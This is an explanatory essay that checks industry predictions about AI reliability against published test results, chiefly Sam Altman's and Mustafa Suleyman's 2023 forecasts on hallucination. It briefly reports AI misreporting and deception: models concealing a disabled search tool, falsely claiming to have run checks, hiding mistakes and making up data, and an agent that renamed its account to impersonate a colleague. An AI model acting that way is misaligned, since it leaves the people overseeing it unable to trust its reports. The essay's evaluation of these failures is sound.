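# Industry predictions about solving AI reliability problems, and how they turned out

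## What counts as a prediction about reliability, and how one is checked

A prediction about AI reliability is a public statement that an AI system will stop making some kind of mistake, or make it far less often, by some date. Company heads, founders and investors have made many such predictions since 2023. Most concern false statements in a chatbot's answers. Others concern agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database, with little human help. Unreliability was the most frequent concern about AI in a study of over 80,000 people by the AI company Anthropic, cited in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

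Whether such a prediction came true depends heavily on the measure used. Several common measures have similar names, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

### What a language model does when it answers

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. To answer a question, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Developers first fit these probabilities to an enormous collection of text, then train the model further to behave as an assistant. The basic procedure doesn't look up facts, but developers can add retrieval, which has the model search documents or the web and answer from what it finds. Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of an AI company, called such systems "plausibility engines" rather than "truth engines" in Axios'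 *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*.

Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, but a private person's birthday follows no such pattern. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the lead author's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as the real date is in autumn.

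Those dates are hallucinations, which are false or invented statements that a language model presents as fact. The term covers statements that conflict with the outside world and statements that conflict with a document the user has supplied. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) lists these separately as factuality errors and faithfulness errors. A hallucination can be a random guess or a misconception that many people share. The definition doesn't include omissions. In a Yale study that Axios reported, AI-drafted medical notes often left out important details such as how long a symptom had lasted. Even if a company fully kept a promise to end hallucination, doctors could still need to check such notes for missing details.

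### Abstention, calibration and the hallucination rate

A model abstains when it declines to answer, or says "I don't know", instead of guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52, got 22 right and got 26 wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1, got 24 right and got 75 wrong. Ranking the models by correct answers alone puts o4-mini first, and this kind of ranking is one reason models guess.

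A hallucination rate is a share of answers that are hallucinations, and it means nothing until someone names the denominator. OpenAI divides by all questions. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built on a database of facts, removes abstentions before dividing in one of its two rates. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, divide by the questions that the model did not answer correctly. Applied to OpenAI's figures, the three methods give very different pictures:

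| Wrong answers as a share of | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 26% | 75% |
| attempted questions | 54% | 76% |
| questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

The newer model's rate is about two-thirds lower than the older model's in the first and last rows, but less than a third lower in the middle one. An executive who had promised to halve hallucinations would have kept that promise according to the first and last rows, but not the middle one.

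A model can also reach zero hallucinations by answering no questions. Jackson and colleagues note that such a model would have come fourth of 36 on their main index, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. A fair test of a promise about hallucination must therefore also count how many questions the system still answers.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If a model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence and about 80 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 55 are right, it is overconfident. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares this to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. But in a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated without helping anyone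 tell which days are more likely to be wet. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure separately whether a model's confidence is higher on the tasks it gets right. They found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, but that this ability to tell good answers from bad had not clearly improved on GAIA, one of their two tests.

Hallucinations can become rarer without any gain in knowledge, because a model with useful confidence estimates can abstain whenever its confidence is low.

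### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Capability is what a system can do at its best, for example in at least one of several tries. Reliability is how consistently it gives correct results over repeated runs and small changes in the task. A model can be capable of a task without being reliable at it, because its output varies from run to run. Some of this variation is deliberate, since most systems choose at random among likely words. Some remains even when temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, is zero, because of rounding in the arithmetic and changing load on the servers.

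Two measures capture the difference. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k tries is correct. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all k tries are correct. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that rebooks flights and succeeds 70% of the time. Over three independent tries:

- pass@3 = 1 − 0.3³ ≈ 97%
- pass^3 = 0.7³ ≈ 34%

A demonstration needs only the 97%. A company that lets the agent handle three customers in a row without supervision gets the 34%.

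The calculation assumes that the model has a 70% chance of solving each task, but a model that always solves 70 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 30 also averages 70%. That model is dependable on the tasks it can solve, and its pass@3 and pass^3 are both 70%. Only repeated runs of the same task can distinguish the two cases.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) used a simulated customer-service test to introduce pass^k, the chance that a model succeeds in all k tries at a task. GPT-4o, then one of the best models, succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 in the retail part was under 25%. Models have become much stronger since then, but on business tasks there is still a wide gap between solving a task once and solving it every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 such tasks 20 times each. The Chinese model Kimi-K3 solved 94% of them at least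 once and 18% every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the best pass^20, at 48%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came fifth on single tries but second on pass^20, so ranking models by accuracy can give a different order from ranking them by reliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) found a gap even on elementary puzzles.

Besides rerunning tasks, Rabanser and colleagues reworded the instructions, made tools fail on purpose and changed data formats, for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They found that accuracy had risen much faster than their overall reliability score. Greater capability could eventually close the gap by itself, since a model that is right on every try also has a pass^k of 100%. But that point is far off for long runs of work, as even a pass^20 of 90% on a task requires a 99.5% success rate on each try.

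### Why small error rates add up over long tasks

The same arithmetic applies to a single task with many steps. If an agent must get 100 steps right, and each independently has a 99% chance of success, the chance that all 100 succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that, at 99% per step, the chance of completing the task drops below one half at 69 steps. To finish 99% of 100-step runs without an error, the agent could make only about one error in 10,000 steps.

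Real errors are rarely independent, and correlation can make the share of flawless runs much higher or lower. At an average of 99% success per step in 100-step runs, all the errors could fall in one run out of 100 that fails at every step, leaving 99% of runs flawless. The same average could also come from exactly one error in every run, leaving no run flawless.

The evidence suggests that errors cluster. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one in the written reasoning it examined. For a given average error rate, clustering raises the share of flawless runs. It also means that a run that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for a file location. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to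 somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

The simple formula leaves out repair, though much depends on it. Wang and colleagues give an illustrative model in which a healthy run picks up an error at 3% of steps, and an uncorrected error becomes irreversible at 5% of steps. Without any repair, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance of fixing an existing error at each step, about 60% survive. An industry prediction could therefore come true because agents get better at catching errors, even if the underlying model makes them just as often.

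For tasks measured in hours instead of steps, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a similar baseline in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This assumes a constant risk of failure per hour. Ord withdrew that assumption in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, writing that the risk seems to fall during a task, based partly on an analysis by Gus Hamilton. With the typical rate of decline that Hamilton estimated, the two-day figure rises to about 35%. But an agent that completes eight-hour tasks half the time would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 25 seconds, compared with seven minutes under the constant-risk assumption. Another curve fits the data about equally well and gives a length some 20 times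 greater than Hamilton's, so Ord calls the 99% figures "deeply uncertain". Any claim that agents have reached 99% on long tasks therefore needs direct measurement at that level.

### The record card and the five verdicts

A prediction is easiest to judge when a standard set of facts about it appears in one place. The card below has eight entries, filled in for an invented prediction.

| Entry | Invented example |
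|---|---|
| Speaker and stake | Head of a firm that sells an office assistant |
| Exact words | "Made-up answers will be largely gone in two years" |
| Date | 1 March 2023 |
| Deadline | 1 March 2025 |
| Resolution criterion | At least 80% fewer false answers per 100 questions on the same test, with no fall in correct answers |
| Reason offered | Larger models will know more |
| Verdict at the deadline | Not met: down from 20 to 6, a fall of 70% |
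| Verdict in December 2026 | Met late: down to 3 in November 2026, a fall of 85% |

The resolution criterion is the measure, threshold and date that decide whether a prediction came true. People who make predictions seldom specify all three. In the example, the 80% threshold is one interpretation of "largely", and someone who takes the word to mean "more than half" would say the prediction came true on time. When two fair readings lead to different verdicts, an assessment should give both.

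With different wording, the same numbers would have led to a different outcome. "Much better" only compares the present with the past, so a fall from 20 false answers in 100 to 6 easily meets it. A prediction that the problem would be "solved" depends on how many errors remain, and it would still be unmet in December 2026, because with three false answers in 100 the user still has to check all 100. Even "solved" can't be taken to require a perfect score, because tests contain mistakes. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that about 3% of that test's items are faulty.

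The verdicts are:

- *Met*: the result reached the criterion by the deadline.
- *Met late*: it reached the criterion afterwards. The delay is the slippage, 20 months in the example.
- *Partly met*: one part of the prediction came true and another did not, or the result held for some of the tasks that the speaker named.
- *Not met*: measurements exist and fall short.
- *Not checkable*: the words give no usable measure or no deadline, or nobody took the measurement.

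Sceptics' predictions are judged by the same rules. A clear success would refute a forecast that models will *never* stop hallucinating, but no amount of time without one would confirm it. Unless that happens, the forecast counts as not checkable, however well it fits the evidence so far.

### Why a list of quotations is not a random sample

People collect the predictions they remember, and a confident promise that failed is more memorable than a modest one that came true. Suppose 100 executives each make one prediction and half are right. If journalists and critics write up 30 of the 50 failures and 6 of the 50 successes, a reader who counts the published cases will find a failure rate of 83%, when the true rate is 50%. Company publicity has the opposite bias, because press offices have an incentive to repeat the forecasts that came true.

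This does not weaken the verdict on any single prediction. How a quotation came to light doesn't change whether the deadline was missed, and researchers can still study why it was missed. But the share of failures in such a collection is very weak evidence of how often the industry is wrong. Estimating that requires forecasts chosen by a fixed rule, without regard to how they turned out.

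## Sam Altman, 2023: hallucination much improved within two years

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke at the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology in Delhi in June 2023, about six months after the company launched ChatGPT. Ganesh Bagler, a professor there, had worked for years on getting AI systems to invent recipes for South Asian dishes, such as new kinds of biryani. A single hallucinated ingredient can spoil a dish, and Bagler asked Altman what could be done about hallucination.

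*Tech experts are starting to doubt...* (O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press article, reports that Altman expected OpenAI to get "the hallucination problem to a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years", or "something like that". By then, he said, "we won't still talk about these". He came close to giving a reason when he said that there is a balance between creativity and perfect accuracy, and that the model would have to learn which of the two a user wanted. He also joked that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anybody else on Earth did. O'Brien took Altman's answer as optimism that stopped short of a commitment.

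The Quint's *From Modi's Office to IIIT Delhi* dates the session to Thursday 8 June 2023. The prediction of eighteen months to two years therefore fell due between 8 December 2024 and 8 June 2025, though "something like that" allows for a slightly later date.

Altman made two predictions in one answer, and they had different outcomes.

| Entry | "A much, much better place" | "We won't still talk about these" |
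|---|---|---|
| Speaker and stake | Head of the company that sells ChatGPT | Same |
| Date | 8 June 2023 | Same |
| Deadline | 8 December 2024 to 8 June 2025 | Same |
| Resolution criterion | At most half as many false answers as before on the same test, with no fall in correct ones | Hallucination no longer a regular subject for the press, users or OpenAI |
| Reason offered | Models will learn when users want accuracy | Follows from the improvement |
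| Verdict at the deadline | Not met on the published tests, which have no result from June 2023 | Not met |
| Verdict in December 2026 | Met late, in August 2025 | Not met |

The halving is one interpretation of "much, much better". Someone who would accept any clear improvement could say the first prediction was met on time, while someone who expected false answers to become rare would judge it more harshly.

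### How paraphrase hardened the claim

Within a day, *"We Will Fix the Hallucination Problem," Says Sam Altman* (Basheer, 2023) published a stronger version of the answer, quoting Altman as saying: "We will fix the hallucination problem; may take a year or two." The same day, *AI hallucination problem is real, working to improve it* (Paul, 2023) condensed a Hindustan Times report of the visit into a much weaker statement.

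| Report | Wording | What it promises | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien | "a much, much better place" | A large improvement | 18 to 24 months |
| Basheer | "We will fix" | An end to the problem | 12 to 24 months |
| Paul | "we're working to improve it" | Effort | None |

Basheer's version omits Altman's opening "I think", predicts an end to hallucination instead of an improvement, and moves the earliest date forward by six months. The prediction in that form clearly failed, because no OpenAI model had stopped hallucinating by June 2025, or has since, while no outcome could have proved Paul's version wrong.

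Altman may have returned to the subject during the session, so the short quotations may not all come from one sentence. But O'Brien gives the question and several consecutive sentences of the reply, so that account is the best basis for a verdict. The short reports also show signs of haste. Paul has Altman describing a balance between creativity and accuracy and then promising to "minimise the latter", which would mean minimising accuracy.

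### Hallucination as part of the appeal

In September 2023 Altman appeared at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference (Fortune, 2023), where an interviewer asked him about the hardest part of dealing with hallucination. According to the text Salesforce published, Altman replied that much of the value of these systems is tied to the fact that they hallucinate, and that people who only want to look something up already have databases. He said a developer could take the "naive" course and forbid a model to say anything it wasn't completely sure of, but the result "won't have the magic that people like so much". Tech Monitor reported the same argument in slightly different words.

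The first half of that argument depends on using "hallucination" loosely. A new biryani recipe contradicts no fact, so it isn't a hallucination unless the model presents it as traditional or includes an ingredient that doesn't exist. A model could in principle invent things when asked to and still never make up a person's birthday.

Altman's point about certainty is stronger. A model that answers only when its confidence is 100% must also withhold every answer in which its confidence is 90%, and if it is well calibrated, nine out of ten of those would have been right. How many correct answers are lost depends on how strict the rule is. On SimpleQA, GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often than o4-mini, and gave 49 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions but only two fewer right ones.

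The Dreamforce remarks also make Basheer's wording a less plausible summary of Altman's view. Altman considered hallucination partly useful, so he probably did not mean that it would disappear.

### SimpleQA and the missing baseline

A fair test of "much better" would compare the ChatGPT of June 2023 with the ChatGPT of June 2025 on the same questions. OpenAI's published SimpleQA results come closest to this, but the earliest OpenAI model they include is GPT-4o, from May 2024. They therefore don't measure any progress in the first eleven months after Altman spoke.

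For the test in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), human trainers wrote questions with one short, indisputable answer, such as the date a Carrie Underwood album went gold. They checked each question against four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept it only if at least one response was wrong. A second trainer then had to reach the same answer independently. A ChatGPT-based grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and each category's share is calculated over all questions.

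The trainers discarded questions that GPT-4 models answered easily, so a model that gets 60% of the remaining questions wrong isn't necessarily wrong 60% of the time in ordinary use. The selection probably also makes later models look a little better than they should. If two models know the same amount but have different gaps, the second will score higher on questions chosen because the first got them wrong.

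OpenAI reported SimpleQA results again in its system card for o3 and o4-mini. A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model, and OpenAI (2025) released this one on 16 April 2025, less than two months before the window closed. Out of every 100 questions:

| Model | Results published | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 38 | 61 | 1 |
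| o1-preview | November 2024 | 43 | 48 | 9 |
| o1 | April 2025 | 47 | 44 | 9 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 49 | 51 | 0 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 20 | 79 | 1 |

o1 gave 28% fewer wrong answers than GPT-4o and more correct ones. The newer o3 gave more wrong answers than o1, only 16% fewer than GPT-4o. Both models were a real improvement on GPT-4o, but neither came close to halving its wrong answers.

The models also consistently overstated their confidence when Wei and colleagues asked them to give it as a percentage. The paper suggests a stricter scoring method for anyone who needs dependable answers. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine, and an unanswered question scores zero, so a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its attempted answers are right. The best model in the 2024 results, o1-preview, got 47% of its attempted answers right.

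SimpleQA tests only short answers. Wei and colleagues left open whether a model that does well on it also makes fewer false statements in long answers, which are closer to what Bagler was asking about.

### PersonQA: a rate that doubled

The figures in the April 2025 card that attracted the most attention came from PersonQA, OpenAI's own test, which asks models for publicly available facts about people. OpenAI reported hallucination rates of 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. Four months into the window, its newest large model, o3, was hallucinating about twice as often on this test as its predecessor, o1.

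OpenAI's explanation was that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", and so makes more correct claims and more false ones. It added that the cause needed more research. Smaller models such as o4-mini know less, so OpenAI had expected their higher rate. The accuracy figures in the same card allow a partial check. The correct and wrong shares add up to well under 100%, which suggests that both are shares of all questions and that the models left the remainder unanswered. On that assumption:

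| PersonQA | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| Wrong | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| Unanswered | 37% | 8% | 16% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 25% | 36% | 57% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 30% | 80% | 75% |

Compared with o1, o3 attempted 29 more questions out of 100 and gave 12 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones. We would expect this result if o3 knew about as much as o1 but guessed on questions that o1 had declined, getting about four in ten of them right. The totals can't rule out that o3 also did worse on questions that both attempted. In either case, users received more false statements about people. Altman had said in Delhi that models would improve by learning when a user wants accuracy, and a model that guesses more has not learned to do that.

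PersonQA has limits as evidence. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, noted that the test is internal to OpenAI and that the company seemed to have shared no further details of it. He found the rise interesting but doubted that it deserved dozens of headlines. On SimpleQA, whose questions are public, o3's rate was 16% higher than o1's, not double. The reversal shows that newer models did not automatically hallucinate less, but not that hallucination in general had doubled.

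### GPT-5, from August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, two months after Altman's two-year window closed. According to Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, the company reported that GPT-5 made about 45% fewer factual errors than GPT-4o on queries resembling those of real users, with web search. This figure doesn't show how often either model made errors, since a fall from 20 errors to 11 and a fall from 2 to 1.1 are both 45% reductions. Iacono also cautions that such comparisons by AI companies combine changes in the model with changes in prompts, tools and test set-up.

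SimpleQA gives a cleaner comparison for OpenAI's small models. In 2024, GPT-4o-mini answered 8.6% of the questions correctly and 90.5% wrongly. A year later, GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly. Wrong answers fell by 71%, which meets the criterion of a halving, and correct answers more than doubled. Some of the difference may come from test conditions, since OpenAI reported that o4-mini answered 79% wrongly in April 2025 and 75% in September, but that four-point gap is small compared with the 64-point fall between the two models.

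The first prediction therefore counts as met two months late. A generous judge could say that "something like that" covers the two months and call it met on time. The evidence for the large models is somewhat weaker because 45% is just short of half, but that figure is measured against GPT-4o rather than the older models people were using when Altman spoke.

Progress after GPT-5 was uneven. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, dated 11 December 2025, introduced GPT-5.2, and Aigazine reported the error rates from the full card. OpenAI had run the models on thousands of prompts that imitate real ChatGPT conversations and checked the answers with another AI model that had web access.

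| | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that were incorrect | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Answers with at least one major error | 7.3% | 8.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.1 was worse than GPT-5 on both measures. Aigazine put the improvement in GPT-5.2 at 30% to 40%, which roughly matches its improvement over GPT-5.1. Its improvement over GPT-5 was smaller, at 27% for claims and 21% for answers.

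The two rows give error rates for the same outputs, one per claim and the other per answer. An answer usually contains several claims, any of which can be wrong. If every answer made seven claims and errors were independent, an error rate of 0.8% per claim would put an error in 1 − 0.992⁷ ≈ 5.5% of answers, close to the reported 5.8%. OpenAI could truthfully advertise that more than 99% of GPT-5.2's claims were correct, even though about one answer in 17 contained a major error.

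### The GPT-6 series, 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, uses another test. OpenAI collected ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error, removed identifying details and had the new model answer instead. It counts how often the new answer contains any error and how often it repeats the one the user reported. OpenAI says Astra makes "substantially fewer factual errors" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the gain is largest when the model has little time to reason. GPT-6 Sol and Luna, two cheaper models released later that month, also improved on their predecessors.

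OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to hallucination, so the rates are much higher than in everyday use. The collection also has a bias, similar to SimpleQA's, that can exaggerate a newer model's improvement. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of questions, but on unrelated ones. On the questions that the older model got wrong, the newer one will be wrong only 10% of the time, so it will look far better without being more accurate overall. The collection also leaves out errors that users didn't notice, which may be the most harmful.

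The same card covers false statements that models make about their own work, which SimpleQA and PersonQA don't measure. In one test, OpenAI set tasks that would normally call for a web search, disabled the search tool and checked whether the model disclosed this in its final message. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose it ten times as often as Astra. In coding tasks chosen to elicit misreporting, such as falsely claiming to have run a check, Sol misreported four times as often as Astra.

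Two later OpenAI cards, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (7 October 2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (26 October 2026), still list only one test under hallucination, which uses user-flagged conversations. Neither SimpleQA nor PersonQA appears there, so the GPT-6 results can't extend the earlier series.

| Results | What the model has to do | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, 2024 and 2025 | Answer short questions that tripped up GPT-4 models | Wrong answers out of all questions |
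| PersonQA, 2025 | Give facts about people | Apparently, wrong answers out of all questions |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Answer realistic queries with web search | Errors relative to GPT-4o |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Respond to prompts that imitate ChatGPT use | Wrong claims, or answers with a major error |
| GPT-6 series, 2026 | Redo conversations in which an earlier model erred | Answers with any error, or with the same error |

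The headline hallucination rates fell from 61% for GPT-4o to 0.8% for GPT-5.2 in little more than a year, mostly because the later tests used ordinary requests instead of obscure trivia and counted claims instead of questions. Outside tests such as AA-Omniscience use still other denominators. It is fairly clear that hallucination has decreased, because OpenAI's comparisons within a single test mostly show improvement from mid-2025 onwards, with GPT-5.1 as an exception. The total improvement since June 2023 is unknown.

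### Whether people stopped talking about it

The second prediction is easier to judge. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* appeared on 4 June 2025, four days before the two years were up. It described a US health department report that cited studies that don't exist and a newspaper supplement that recommended invented books by real authors. In May alone, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had logged more than 30 legal decisions that involved hallucinated material from lawyers.

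In May 2025, OpenAI opened a public web page showing its models' hallucination rates, according to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*. That September, the company wrote that hallucinations "remain a fundamental challenge for all large language models", in a passage quoted by Samaa TV.

Little had changed by late 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* has a separate heading for "Factuality" among the qualities meant to attract customers. In the same month, the company disclosed six cases of its models hiding mistakes and making up data, which Constantin (2026) covered in *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*.

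Most listeners would have taken "these" in Altman's answer to mean hallucinations in general, since he had just spoken of "the hallucination problem." But the word could also refer only to errors like the hallucinated recipe. On that reading the prediction can't be checked, because nobody seems to have measured how often chatbots get biryani recipes wrong.

Public discussion is also a poor measure of how often models are wrong. If the error rate falls by three-quarters while use grows tenfold, the number of errors still rises two and a half times, and journalists have more of them to write about. People also hand more serious work to a system as it improves, so each remaining error can do more harm. Altman's second prediction relied on people no longer noticing a much smaller hallucination problem, so it could fail even though the first came true.

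In spring 2026, Altman made a narrower forecast, that fixing a fault in ChatGPT's voice mode would take perhaps another year. It concerns one fault in one product, so users will be able to check it directly, and it remains open until about spring 2027.

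## Mustafa Suleyman, 2023: hallucination largely eliminated by 2025

In June 2023, Mustafa Suleyman made a bolder prediction than Altman's. Suleyman, who then ran Inflection AI, the start-up behind the chatbot Pi, wrote on Twitter (now X) that the hallucinations of large language models would be "largely eliminated by 2025". He called this "a big deal" and said it mattered far more than "the threat of the models getting things a bit wrong today".

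In *AI gets accurate*, Crovitz quotes the replies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher best known for warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, answered, "Bet?" Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, said he had offered Suleyman a $25,000 bet and had not yet received a reply. He asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to double it. Sridhar Ramaswamy, a former Google executive who had founded the search engine Neeva, asked Suleyman to elaborate and point to relevant papers. Crovitz quotes no answer to Ramaswamy.

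Marcus later wrote that Suleyman had "defined 'largely eliminated' as model still goofs 20% of the time". The figure comes only from Marcus, who was attacking the prediction when he reported it. Suleyman does not appear to have taken the bet.

The deadline is also ambiguous, because "by 2025" can mean by the start of that year (about 18 months after the post) or by the end of it (about 30 months after).

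| Entry | Suleyman's prediction |
|---|---|
| Speaker and stake | Head of a company that made a chatbot |
| Exact words | Hallucinations "largely eliminated by 2025" |
| Date | June 2023 |
| Deadline | 31 December 2024 or 31 December 2025 |
| Resolution criterion | Errors at most 20% of the time, according to Marcus |
| Reason offered | None in the posts that Crovitz quotes |
| Verdict at the deadline | Not met on hard factual questions at either date; met on everyday prompts by the end of 2025 |
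| Verdict in December 2026 | Met late on hard factual questions, if the 20% is a share of all questions |

The verdict would be harsher without Marcus's figure. Most people would expect "largely eliminated" to mean that false answers had become rare, and one in five is not rare. The prediction failed by that stricter standard on hard factual questions at both dates.

### What the 20% is a share of

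It is unclear which questions the threshold of "20% of the time" applies to. If Suleyman meant everyday questions, chatbots may already have met it when he made the prediction in 2023. On harder material, the target was demanding. NewsGuard, the news-rating company where Crovitz is co-chief executive, had tested ChatGPT and Google's Bard on false news stories from its database, and the chatbots spread the falsehoods between 80% and 98% of the time. Reaching 20% on that test would mean removing at least three-quarters of the failures.

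Crovitz also predicted that in 2024 models would "begin to stop" making things up, because AI companies earn money from businesses and governments that insist on trustworthy information. That incentive doesn't show that the companies would succeed, and almost any improvement would count as beginning to stop. Crovitz had a stake as well, because NewsGuard licenses its ratings to Microsoft for use in a chatbot.

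### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience is useful for checking the 20% because readers can use its results to calculate the error rate with several denominators. Jackson and colleagues used an AI agent to build the original 6,000 questions from facts in authoritative publications on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering. They wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and checked the difficulty by testing models from many companies. The agent also reworded or removed ambiguous questions. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

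The model under test has no documents and no web access. Its instructions are to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model then compares the response with the reference answer and assigns one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place:

| Response | Grade |
|---|---|
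| 24.8 | Correct |
| 25 | Partially correct |
| 28.0 | Incorrect |
| "I'm not certain" without checking a source | Not attempted |

These grades produce three figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions, including those with partial answers or abstentions, that it answers incorrectly. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. A guess raises the net score on average only if it has a better than even chance of being right.

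In October 2026 the firm replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis. It removed questions that had become too easy for current models.

### From the published rate to a share of all questions

Suppose a model answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly, gets 20 wrong and leaves 20 unanswered. Its hallucination rate on this test is 20 out of 40, or 50%, although it gave a wrong answer to only 20% of the questions. The conversion is:

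share of all questions answered wrongly = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the same result, apart from rounding.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports an accuracy of 48% and a hallucination rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The 4% applies to the 52% of questions the model didn't answer correctly, so it answered about 2% of all questions wrongly (0.52 × 0.04).

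OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% at maximum effort, the setting that lets it reason longest, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The article doesn't give Astra's accuracy but says that only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate. Fable's accuracy is 79%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%, which imply an accuracy of about 65%. Astra's accuracy should therefore be between 65% and 79%, and its share of wrong answers between 12% and 21%. Its share of wrong answers is below the 20% threshold if its accuracy is above 66%, which is very likely.

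| Model, autumn 2026 | Accuracy | Published hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers graded correct or incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | 12% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 65% to 79% | 59% | 12% to 21% | 14% to 24% |

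If the 20% is a share of all questions, four of these models pass, and Astra almost certainly does too. If it refers to the published hallucination rate, only the two Gemini models pass. Judged by Opus 5.5 alone, Suleyman would win the bet under the fourth column and narrowly lose it under the fifth.

A low share of wrong answers doesn't make a model the best choice. Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gives 31 more correct answers than Argon and about 10 more wrong ones. Argon is the better choice only for someone who thinks one wrong answer does more harm than about three correct ones do good. The net score gives correct and wrong answers equal weight, so Fable scores 67 and Argon 46.

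Very small models can also pass while knowing little. MiniCPM5-1B, a model far smaller than any in the table, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, on the September 2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis. A model with that rate answers at most 1% of all questions wrongly, however few it answers correctly.

Results also depend on the version of the test. On the older questions, Argon had an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 15%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), so it answered about 8% of all questions wrongly in September, compared with 2% in October. Removing easy questions should have raised that share, so something else in the questions, the grading or the model must also have changed. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate only went from 51% to 50%. A difference of a few points between versions of the test is therefore weak evidence that a model has improved.

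### Hard questions at the two deadlines

AA-Omniscience did not exist at the end of 2024. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o1 gave wrong answers to 44% of all questions, more than twice Suleyman's reported limit.

Artificial Analysis launched its test in November 2025, about six weeks before the later deadline. The table's figures come from Jackson and colleagues, except those for Gemini 3 Pro, which come from *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*.

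| Model, late 2025 | Accuracy | Published hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 88% | 40% |
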